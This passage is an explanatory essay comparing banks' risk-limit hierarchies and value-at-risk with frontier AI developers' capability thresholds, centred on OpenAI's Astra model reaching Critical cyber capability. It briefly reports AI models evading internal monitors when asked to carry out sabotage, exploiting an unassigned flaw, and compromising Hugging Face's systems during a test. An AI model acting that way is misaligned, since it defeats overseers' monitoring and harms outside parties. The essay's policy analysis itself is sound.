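# Bank risk limits as a model for operational limits at frontier AI developers

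## How a bank divides its risk appetite into limits

A risk limit is a measurable bound on how much risk one part of a bank may take. Banks earn money by taking risks, so the board of directors decides how much risk the whole bank will accept, and risk managers divide that amount among business lines, trading desks and individual traders. A trader can then buy and sell without asking permission for each deal, while the board still has a rough idea of how much the bank could lose. This nested set of limits is called a limit hierarchy.

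Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, have a similar problem. Their leaders must also decide how much risk to accept, and many employees then use up some of that risk through smaller decisions about who can use a model, with what tools, and under how much supervision. Whether a bank's approach would work for these companies depends on the system that supports its limits, much of which exists only because trading losses are frequent and measured in money.

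### From the board to the trader

The common vocabulary comes from the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The Board, which works on financial regulation for the G20 governments, had found in 2011 that frameworks banks and supervisors could act on and measure were still uncommon. Its principles distinguish four things that people in banks had often confused.

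Risk capacity is the most risk a bank could take on with its present resources without breaching its obligations, which include regulators' capital and liquidity requirements and its duties to depositors, shareholders and customers. Risk appetite is the total amount and types of risk the bank chooses to accept within that capacity. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines, legal entities, types of risk and concentrations, such as heavy lending to one industry. The risk profile is an assessment of the bank's actual exposures at one moment.

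The board approves the risk appetite, and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer turn it into limits. Heads of business lines are responsible for the risk in their own units. The risk function monitors exposures independently of the people who profit from them, and internal audit checks whether the arrangement works. At the Singapore bank DBS, for example, the board acts through its risk management committee to set both the appetite and the limits that guide risk-taking (*Annual Report 2025*).

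Deutsche Bank's *Pillar 3 Report 2025*, a disclosure that European law requires, describes how the bank divides its limits further. The Management Board sets group-wide limits on market risk from trading. Market Risk Management, a department in the independent risk function, divides these limits among the divisions and their business units based on agreed business plans. Senior staff in the department then split each unit's share among portfolios, regions and types of market risk. The business units must stay within these limits, and the risk managers check the units daily, weekly or monthly, depending on the measure.

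The trading desk is the lowest level of the hierarchy. The Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk*, part of the international rules on bank capital, describes it as a group of traders or trading accounts that carries out a well-defined strategy within a clear risk management structure. A desk has one or two head traders, and every trading account belongs to only one desk, so every position falls under one desk's limits. Senior management reviews those limits at least once a year. Each trader needs a well-defined mandate. The desk produces risk reports at least weekly, and the bank must prepare daily reports of exposures, limit breaches and the responses to those breaches. A companion chapter from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, requires that dealers have autonomy to enter into and manage positions within agreed limits, so their superiors don't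 have to decide every trade.

### What makes a bound a limit

The Financial Stability Board wants each limit to be an allocation from the bank's aggregate risk appetite, so not every rule against doing something dangerous counts as a limit. A limit should also be measurable, specific to the bank's actual portfolio, and based on assumptions about what could happen next. Staff must be able to report against it and must monitor it regularly. It should not be overly complicated, ambiguous or subjective, and a bank should not just copy its competitors' limits or default to the regulatory ones.

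The most important requirement is that the bank must be able to aggregate and disaggregate the measures behind its limits. It divides a total into shares down the hierarchy, then combines the shares actually in use back up the hierarchy and compares the result with the total. A ban on trading with a certain country can be a good rule, but the bank cannot include it in these calculations because it is hard to say what fraction of the bank's risk appetite the ban uses.

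Aggregation also lets a bank move risk between business lines. If a business line needs a higher limit to pursue an opportunity, the Financial Stability Board allows the increase as long as the bank stays within its overall appetite. The bank might reduce risk in another line or transfer another line's unused limit. This makes sense only if a unit of risk in one line is roughly equivalent to a unit in the other.

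The Financial Stability Board's principles make an exception that matters for AI. They accept limits based on qualitative assessment for risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation. Banks therefore already use some limits that cannot be added together, but they use them alongside quantitative limits and rely on the quantitative ones to divide up their overall risk appetite.

### A cascade in numbers

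Banks usually measure trading risk by value-at-risk (VaR), the amount that losses over a stated period should stay within, with a stated probability. Deutsche Bank manages its trading with a one-day 99% VaR. A VaR of €30 million means a 1 in 100 chance that tomorrow's loss will be €30 million or more.

The bank calculates the figure by taking the daily changes in interest rates, share prices, currencies and other market factors over one past year and applying them to the positions it holds today. Each day's changes produce a hypothetical profit or loss on today's portfolio. With about 260 trading days in a year, the 99% VaR lies near the second or third worst of those results.

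For example, a hypothetical bank could lose €2 billion before breaching its capital requirement, and this amount is its capacity. Its board is willing to run a one-day VaR of €120 million across all trading, which is far below capacity because VaR measures the loss on a bad day, not the worst possible day. The risk function gives the equities division a limit of €80 million and the bonds and currencies division a limit of €60 million. Within that second division, the bond desk receives €30 million and the currency desk €40 million. The head of the bond desk gives one trader a limit of €10 million.

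Suppose the trader has a VaR limit of €10 million and deals in a single bond whose price, judging by the past year, falls by 1% or more on one day in a hundred. A €1 billion holding then has a VaR of €10 million, so the trader may buy up to €1 billion of the bond without anyone's approval. If the market becomes twice as volatile, the VaR of the same holding rises to €20 million, and the trader has an excess (an amount of risk above the limit) of €10 million without having made a trade. This is why the Financial Stability Board cares about measurability, which can keep a bank from unknowingly exceeding its capacity when market conditions change.

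The desk limits look wrong at first. They add up to 70, and the division has only 60. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the desks' losses relate to each other. Suppose that both desks use their limits in full and that their daily results jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. A 99% VaR is then about 2.33 times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread, and VaRs combine by the same formula as standard deviations:

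combined VaR = √(30² + 40² + 2 × ρ × 30 × 40)

Here ρ is the correlation between the desks' results. If the results are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and the combined VaR is √2,500, or 50. If they move together perfectly, ρ is 1 and the combined VaR is √4,900, or 70. The same two desks, each exactly at its limit, leave the division comfortably inside its 60 in one case and well over it in the other. The division is safe so long as the correlation stays below about 0.46. (The board's 120 has the same margin over its divisions, since every figure one level up is double.)

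Real banks rely on this effect. Deutsche Bank reports a total VaR lower than the sum of the VaRs for its separate types of risk, and explains that simple addition would assume that all the losses happen at once. VaRs are therefore not strictly additive, but a bank can combine them by a known rule if it can estimate how the losses move together. It makes that estimate from past data too.

### What the arithmetic needs

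The cascade relies on a common unit, on past losses and on current prices.

The common unit is money lost at a stated probability. A euro lost on bonds hurts the bank as much as a euro lost on currencies, so a desk trading one can share a limit with a desk trading the other. Deutsche Bank values VaR because the bank can use it to compare the risk of different businesses, and let positions offset each other, on one scale.

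Banks use past losses both to estimate probabilities and to check those estimates. Every trading day, Deutsche Bank compares the previous day's VaR with what an unchanged portfolio would have gained or lost. If a 99% model is correct, losses should exceed VaR on two or three days a year. In 2025 they did so twice, both times in early April, when American tariff announcements shook the markets. If losses exceeded VaR on twenty days, the model would be obviously wrong within the year, and few fields that deal with serious risks get such quick feedback.

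VaR depends heavily on which period of market data the bank uses. At the end of 2025, Deutsche Bank's ten-day VaR was €61.2 million. The bank also calculates a stressed VaR, using the same systems and trade information but market data from a year of the European debt crisis of 2011–12. That figure was €281.9 million, more than four times as high. VaR also doesn't measure how large a loss might be once it passes the 99% mark. Expected shortfall does, by averaging the losses in a stated fraction of the worst cases, but it needs data on even rarer days.

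When events are rare enough, a bank gets no feedback on its estimates. Deutsche Bank estimates a loss from defaults and credit downgrades that it should exceed in only one year out of a thousand, and it acknowledges that it cannot test this estimate directly against outcomes. It relies instead on stress tests, checks of how much the estimate changes when the assumptions change, and reviews of the model's logic. There is still historical data for the estimate's inputs, since rating agencies have long recorded which borrowers default.

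Bank staff revalue every position in the trading book at current prices each day, a practice known as mark-to-market. This lets the bank compare its risk profile with its limits using figures no more than about a day old.

All of this describes market risk, where banks' mathematical methods work best. An AI accident looks more like operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, human error, fraud and outside events. Regulators have come to trust banks' own models of operational risk less. Deutsche Bank notes that since January 2025, European banks have had to set their capital for operational risk with a standard formula instead of an internal model.

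### The decisions of an AI developer

A frontier AI developer's risky decisions concern models rather than positions in bonds. The four main ones are to train a model, to use it inside the company, to release it, and to widen access to it afterwards.

OpenAI no longer treats training as harmless, even though nobody outside can reach the model yet. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Internal use brings its own dangers, because a company's models may work on its code and systems. For that stage, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, prescribes alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour. During research the emphasis is on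 containing the model in a closed environment, and after release it is on preventing misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

Widening access to a model gets less attention as a separate decision. A developer might offer one to twenty security firms in March and to everyone in June. The model is the same, but far more people could misuse it, which a banker would call greater exposure to the same instrument.

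The risk that matters in all four decisions is catastrophic harm: harm on the scale of mass deaths or billions of dollars of damage, through misuse of a model or loss of control over it. California has put a version of this into law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive's copy of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, contains the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

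- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm a model does in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they assess dangerous capabilities and how they review safeguards before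 deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The statute mentions internal use separately because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen et al., 2026) describes California's law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California law and European rules, and the framework uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

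The definition seems workable as a legal trigger, but it would be a poor starting point for a hierarchy of limits. It sets a severity but no probability, since "foreseeable and material" might describe a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. It covers losses of lives or dollars without saying how to weigh one against the other. It also counts only the harm from a "single incident", whereas a bank would add up its losses. A hundred separate incidents that each destroyed $50 million of property would cause $5 billion of damage, and none would meet the threshold.

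Developers have not filled these gaps with a measure of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' published safety documents and found none that expressed risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers most often decide what is acceptable using capability thresholds, which treat a model's abilities as a proxy for risk. Since the 2025 assessment, OpenAI has said that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the tiers that guide its decisions still describe abilities, such as giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

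### The proposed counterparts

Capability thresholds are the most developed of four practices that might serve as an AI developer's equivalent of a bank's limits. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

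An access tier is a class of users who get a defined version of a model with defined safeguards. For example, vetted security researchers might get a version that answers requests the public version refuses. An exposure cap limits how widely or how often people may use a model, or how autonomously it may act. Delegated authority is the power to accept risk up to a stated level without asking a higher body. A developer could in principle grant it to a product or research team, as a bank grants it to a desk.

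The table sets these beside the parts of a bank they resemble, together with the places where the comparison may break down.

| In a bank | At a frontier AI developer | Proposed as |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a type of risk | Capability threshold for a type of danger | Counterpart |
| Mandate stating what a trader may deal in | Access tier stating who may use which version | Counterpart |
| Limit on the size of a position | Exposure cap on users, volume or autonomy | Counterpart |
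| Desk's freedom to trade within its limits | Delegated authority for a team | Counterpart |
| Common unit: money lost at a stated probability | No agreed measure that adds up across dangers | Point of failure |
| Past losses to estimate and test the model | No loss history for catastrophes | Point of failure |
| Current prices, updated daily | No market price for catastrophic risk | Point of failure |

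## Capability thresholds in developers' published safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers publish their capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The frameworks differ a good deal, but METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists nine recurring features in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities.

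### From a danger to a safeguard

OpenAI tracks three categories of risk under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025. They are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. For each category, the framework defines capability thresholds in words. In biology, a model is at High if it can help a novice make a known threat. It is at Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

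The next step is to test the model. Giving it to novices and seeing whether they produce a weapon would be conclusive but unacceptable, so OpenAI uses proxy tests, such as questions about why a virology experiment failed.

Someone must then decide whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group receives separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and assesses how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

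Under its safety framework, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the High capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, because it could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have followed much the same sequence under other names. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold short of each one to give staff time to prepare. Anthropic has tied its thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the third-level safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although it had not established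 that the model needed those safeguards.

OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This matters because a good result on these tests does not establish that a model has reached a threshold, although a poor one can help to show that the model is below it.

### The marks on the tests

Some of the stand-in tests have a numerical mark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, contains eight such tests for biology. The table gives Astra's best score where OpenAI tested more than one version, and the four High scores are adjusted for questions the model refused to answer.

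| Test | Level it informs | OpenAI's mark | Astra's score | Mark reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | 63.1% | Yes |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | High | 54% | 45.4% | No |
| Knowledge that specialists seldom write down | High | 80% | 90.0% | Yes |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | 63.5% | Yes |
| Predicting how well altered viral shells package | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | No |
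| Predicting the effect of mutations on a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | No |
| Predicting how a virus and its bacterial host evolve | Critical | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 | No |

OpenAI concluded that Astra should keep its High safeguards for biology and did not need Critical ones. For each of the three tests on troubleshooting and protocols, the mark is roughly what a human expert at the 80th percentile scored. To set the marks for three of the four Critical tests, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It describes these marks as preliminary and hard to set, and expects to change them.

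Test scores measure risk only indirectly. Scoring 63% where a good virologist scores 31% shows that a model is useful in a laboratory, but not how much more likely an attack has become, and OpenAI publishes no method for converting one into the other. It also publishes no rule for combining the tests when a model passes three and fails one. Instead, OpenAI makes what it calls a holistic judgment, which also takes into account expert testing and doubts about the tests themselves.

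xAI, the developer of the Grok models, went further and tied deployment itself to scores. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set two marks. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on dangerous subjects, and it should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with access to the tests and the model could check compliance, which is more than one can say for "sufficiently minimize".

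The pass marks are still arbitrary because no argument connects them to an amount of harm. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. A bank can also set its value-at-risk (VaR) limit too high, but it at least knows how much it has agreed to lose.

### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical level in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold under either of two conditions:

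- It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. This uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards, so OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring of the model's reasoning to all agentic uses of Astra, including training.

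Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated, because the model may have learned about old flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in with another it recalled from memory. OpenAI then built a test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

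OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the defences in the public version, which Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

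On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had not published a minimum score for this decision, and the evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor solved 34, but Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, but it took the more cautious reading.

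OpenAI released the model two days later, having judged that the new safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, partly because it restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra had become harder to monitor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The framework states no level at which a weakness like this would block a release.

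The Critical rating slowed OpenAI's work and raised its costs, although it is hard to separate the effect of the threshold from that of an accident. Some weeks before, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the accident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

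Another unreleased model, not Astra, was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI had placed no model at Critical before Astra. A model below the Critical threshold had therefore already caused harm outside the company during development, when the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards only for Critical models.

### Thresholds against the properties of a bank limit

Several of the Financial Stability Board's requirements for a risk limit apply fairly well to capability thresholds. The thresholds apply to particular models, much as a limit should fit a bank's actual portfolio. They also rest on assumptions about what could happen next. For cybersecurity, OpenAI considered a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Staff can also report against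 the thresholds, as they did in August.

The Board also wanted limits that are not ambiguous or subjective, and capability thresholds do worse on this criterion. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. The threshold depends on whether a model automates attacks, but a model might make human attackers much more effective well before it automates anything. Two honest committees could disagree about whether a model meets the threshold given the same results, which would rarely happen with a VaR of €31 million and a limit of €30 million.

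A bank's position can exceed its limit without a trade if the market moves. Similarly, a released model can cross a capability threshold if someone builds better software tools around it, since the tools may let it do things it could not do when its developer tested it. OpenAI allows for this by treating the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. This precaution is sensible, but it does not give the company an up-to-date measure of what the models already in use can do.

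The deepest difference is that a capability threshold applies to each model separately, without counting models toward a shared limit. In the example of the bank, the bond desk's VaR and the currency desk's VaR both counted against their division's limit of €60 million. Suppose a developer has two models just below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Neither triggers the Critical safeguards, nor do the two together, and the developer could add a third or a tenth such model without triggering them.

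Suppose the threshold corresponded to a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and each model carried a 0.9% chance. If the risks were independent, two such models would together carry a chance of about 1.8%, and ten would carry about 8.6%, even though every model complied with the framework.

OpenAI's releases in September 2026 follow this pattern. Less than three weeks after Astra, it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models from the same family. It rated both High in cybersecurity and in biology, and gave them the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 predecessors. Because these ratings describe what Sol and Luna can do, they would have been the same if Astra had never come out, or if ten times as many people were going to use the cheaper models. Under a bank's system, the new releases would have used up part of a limit, and someone would have had to check how much was left.

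Without a total, the other operations of a limit hierarchy aren't possible. A developer far below its biology threshold can't transfer the unused risk to cybersecurity, because the two thresholds share no unit. Nor can it allocate a tenth of the High level to a product team.

The thresholds also do not distinguish between large and small excesses. A model that barely reaches Critical and one that goes far beyond it are both classified as Critical, although the company may choose stronger safeguards for the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still sorts the company's cybersecurity tests by the Critical level that Astra had reached in September. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework*.

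### Stating the risk itself

A developer could avoid some of these problems by stating how much risk it will accept. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for such risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much an AI system may increase the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. A capability threshold for the same danger would describe what the model can do for the criminals without stating the probability.

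Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm, and capabilities matter only as a cause of it. Stating a probability and severity would also let a developer compare dangers with each other and with a model's benefits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that a developer that never states its risk tolerance still has one, implicit in its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it. The paper also argues that if a company relaxes a written tolerance, everyone can see the change.

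The argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. To learn whether a model raises the chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.1 percentage points, a developer would have to know how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many would turn to the model, and where they would fail without it. A developer under commercial pressure could also choose assumptions that gave it the answer it wanted. Koessler and colleagues accept most of this. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. If risk estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly in those decisions.

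Siméon Campos and colleagues (2025) drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking to propose a scheme that links a risk tolerance to two kinds of indicator. The risk tolerance is the most risk that the developer will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator paired with it must reach a set value too. The developer has to show, using a model of how the harm would come about, that each pair keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. If it can't meet the required control value, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

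Here is a made-up example. A developer will tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that misuse of its model leads to a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of damage. Its risk indicator is the share of tasks that the model solves on a test of hacking. The developer's analysts believe that once the model solves half of them, about 1,000 criminal groups a year will seriously try to use it for a major attack, and that each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Without safeguards, the expected number of catastrophes would be

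1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 per year

or roughly one chance in ten each year, a hundred times too much. The safeguards therefore have to stop 99% of the groups. The rule reads: if the model solves 50% of the hacking tasks, the safeguards must stop at least 99% of simulated attackers.

This rule is clear and anyone can check it, but it depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000, which the analysts settled on without having seen any such catastrophe. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the safeguards have to stop 99.9% rather than 99%. The scheme does give a reason for the 99% and a specific estimate that people can dispute.

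OpenAI has published figures that resemble both kinds of indicator. The biology scores are risk indicators, and Astra's refusal of 91.5% of the trick prompts would serve as a control indicator, though it covers only one of several layers of safeguards. The tolerance and the reasoning that would connect the two are missing, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5% was comfortably enough, barely enough, or too low without the other layers. Similarly, according to the critique of the 2025 revision, it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice for safeguards against misuse.

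Since September 2026, OpenAI has described safety cases as its long-term goal for training. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risk, common in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI doubts that it can soon make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case could explain why a set of safeguards is sufficient, which a capability threshold alone doesn't do, but its author would still need to know how much risk is acceptable.

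The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, already requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each serious risk. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable. They must also allow a safety margin and go ahead only if each risk is acceptable.

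The Code also requires developers to judge whether the *overall* risk from a model is acceptable. This is closer to a bank's aggregate risk limit than anything in the *Preparedness Framework*, but it covers only one model at a time, and the Code gives no method for combining the tiers for biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI may soon have trouble meeting the requirement for an unreached tier. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 partly to satisfy the Code, and the framework's highest cybersecurity tier has the same two conditions as the Critical threshold, which Astra has since met. The framework therefore has no cybersecurity tier that Astra hasn't reached, and OpenAI needs to add one.

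### What the scoring studies found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt to grade the frameworks. The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from a scheme by Campos and colleagues. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the process. For each company on each criterion, the researchers gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

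Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

A company that matched the best in the group on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers suggest that companies can take governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that don't exist yet. If that is right, developers should find it much easier to borrow banks' committees and reporting lines than their methods for calculating limits.

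These percentages are based on criteria that are partly the scorers' own, since Campos is one of the scorers, so a company that manages risk well in some other way would get a low score. The researchers assessed only whether a commitment was present, not its quality. They also used the 2025 versions of the frameworks, and several companies have changed theirs since. But the low scores on risk tolerance don't depend much on the choice of criteria, because a reader can search the documents for a probability and not find one.

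A larger problem is that a framework describes what a company intends to do, and the company may do less or more than that. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs that it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It disclosed this in August, when it announced that it was extending the monitoring. Even a careful reader of the *Preparedness Framework* couldn't have known how much of the company's work was monitored.

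Developers often keep the evidence behind a particular decision private as well. OpenAI published only a summary of its report on Astra's safeguards because the full report contains details that could help attackers. That is reasonable, but outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust. A bank also keeps most of its internal limits private, though a supervisor can inspect them.

### Added risk, compared with what?

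Many risk judgements about AI concern marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a world without it. The size of that risk depends on the baseline. A model that explains how anthrax spreads may add no risk if people can already find the same explanation with a search engine. Few people would want a developer to withhold that explanation, and California's law makes an exception for such cases.

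The baseline becomes disputed when it includes other companies' AI models. A developer can argue that if a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, holding back its own would deprive customers of something without protecting anyone. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written versions of this argument into their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first determine that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly.

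The objection to such a baseline is that it moves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Suppose each new release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 10% relative to the previous release, and every developer considers that increase negligible. After ten releases, the chance is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was, even though no developer has broken a rule and each release raised the risk by only 10% over the one before.

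A fixed baseline prevents this. In biology, OpenAI compares what novices can do with a model's help to what they could do with the tools available in 2021, so other companies' later releases can't weaken the standard. But the comparison becomes less informative about each new release over time. Many models would now give a novice more help than the tools of 2021 could, and the comparison doesn't measure how much the newest one adds to what people can already get.

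Banks also measure marginal risk. A risk manager may ask how much a new trade would add to the bank's total VaR. But the bank also measures the total and limits it, so a series of small additions eventually reaches the limit. Each AI developer can estimate how much risk it adds, but no one tracks the total across developers. The marginal approach would be much less worrying if someone did.

### Whose appetite counts

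A bank's board chooses its risk appetite, and the bank's shareholders bear the first losses. A failing bank also hurts depositors and taxpayers, so regulators limit the board's choice through capital requirements.

A frontier developer differs from a bank in who bears the losses and in whether capital can absorb them. The people who would die in an engineered pandemic mostly own no shares in the company and may never have used its products. A developer could promise to pay for $1 billion of property damage, but it can't hold a reserve against mass deaths, so its risk capacity, in the banking sense, is undefined for the harms that matter most.

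Developers currently set their own risk appetite. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, on the recommendation of the company's own Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI paid for the delay and the extra computing, and it earns the revenue from the model, but outsiders bear most of the remaining catastrophic risk. This gives even a careful company a reason to accept more risk than the public would.

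The law does little to change these incentives. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, a thousandth of the property damage threshold in the state's definition of a catastrophe, though the developer could also face lawsuits. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is also legally unclear what would count as a violation. A precise risk tolerance gives a regulator something definite to enforce, unlike a promise to keep risk "acceptable". The penalty may therefore discourage developers from stating the precise tolerances that Koessler and colleagues want.

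Koessler and colleagues think that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds. Governments, which citizens can vote out, already make such decisions about nuclear plants and aircraft. The practical objection is that developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, and that a threshold written into law could be out of date within months.

That objection is stronger against capability thresholds than against risk thresholds. A regulator needs detailed knowledge of current models to decide which hacking skills are dangerous, but much less to decide that a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe is too high. It could then leave developers to show that their risk stays below that level. The harder problem is that a pandemic or a self-spreading cyberattack would cross borders, so a tolerance chosen in California or Brussels would also apply to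 people who had no vote on it.

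## Access tiers and caps on deployment in released systems

Access tiers give different users different versions of a model, and exposure caps limit how much anyone can do with it. Unlike OpenAI's capability thresholds, both practices take into account how many people will use the model. A developer that can't make a model safe for everyone can use them to release it to some people, or for some purposes, and widen access later.

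### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic tried three versions of this in 2026. In April it gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. These organisations were to use the model to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This gave them some time to repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

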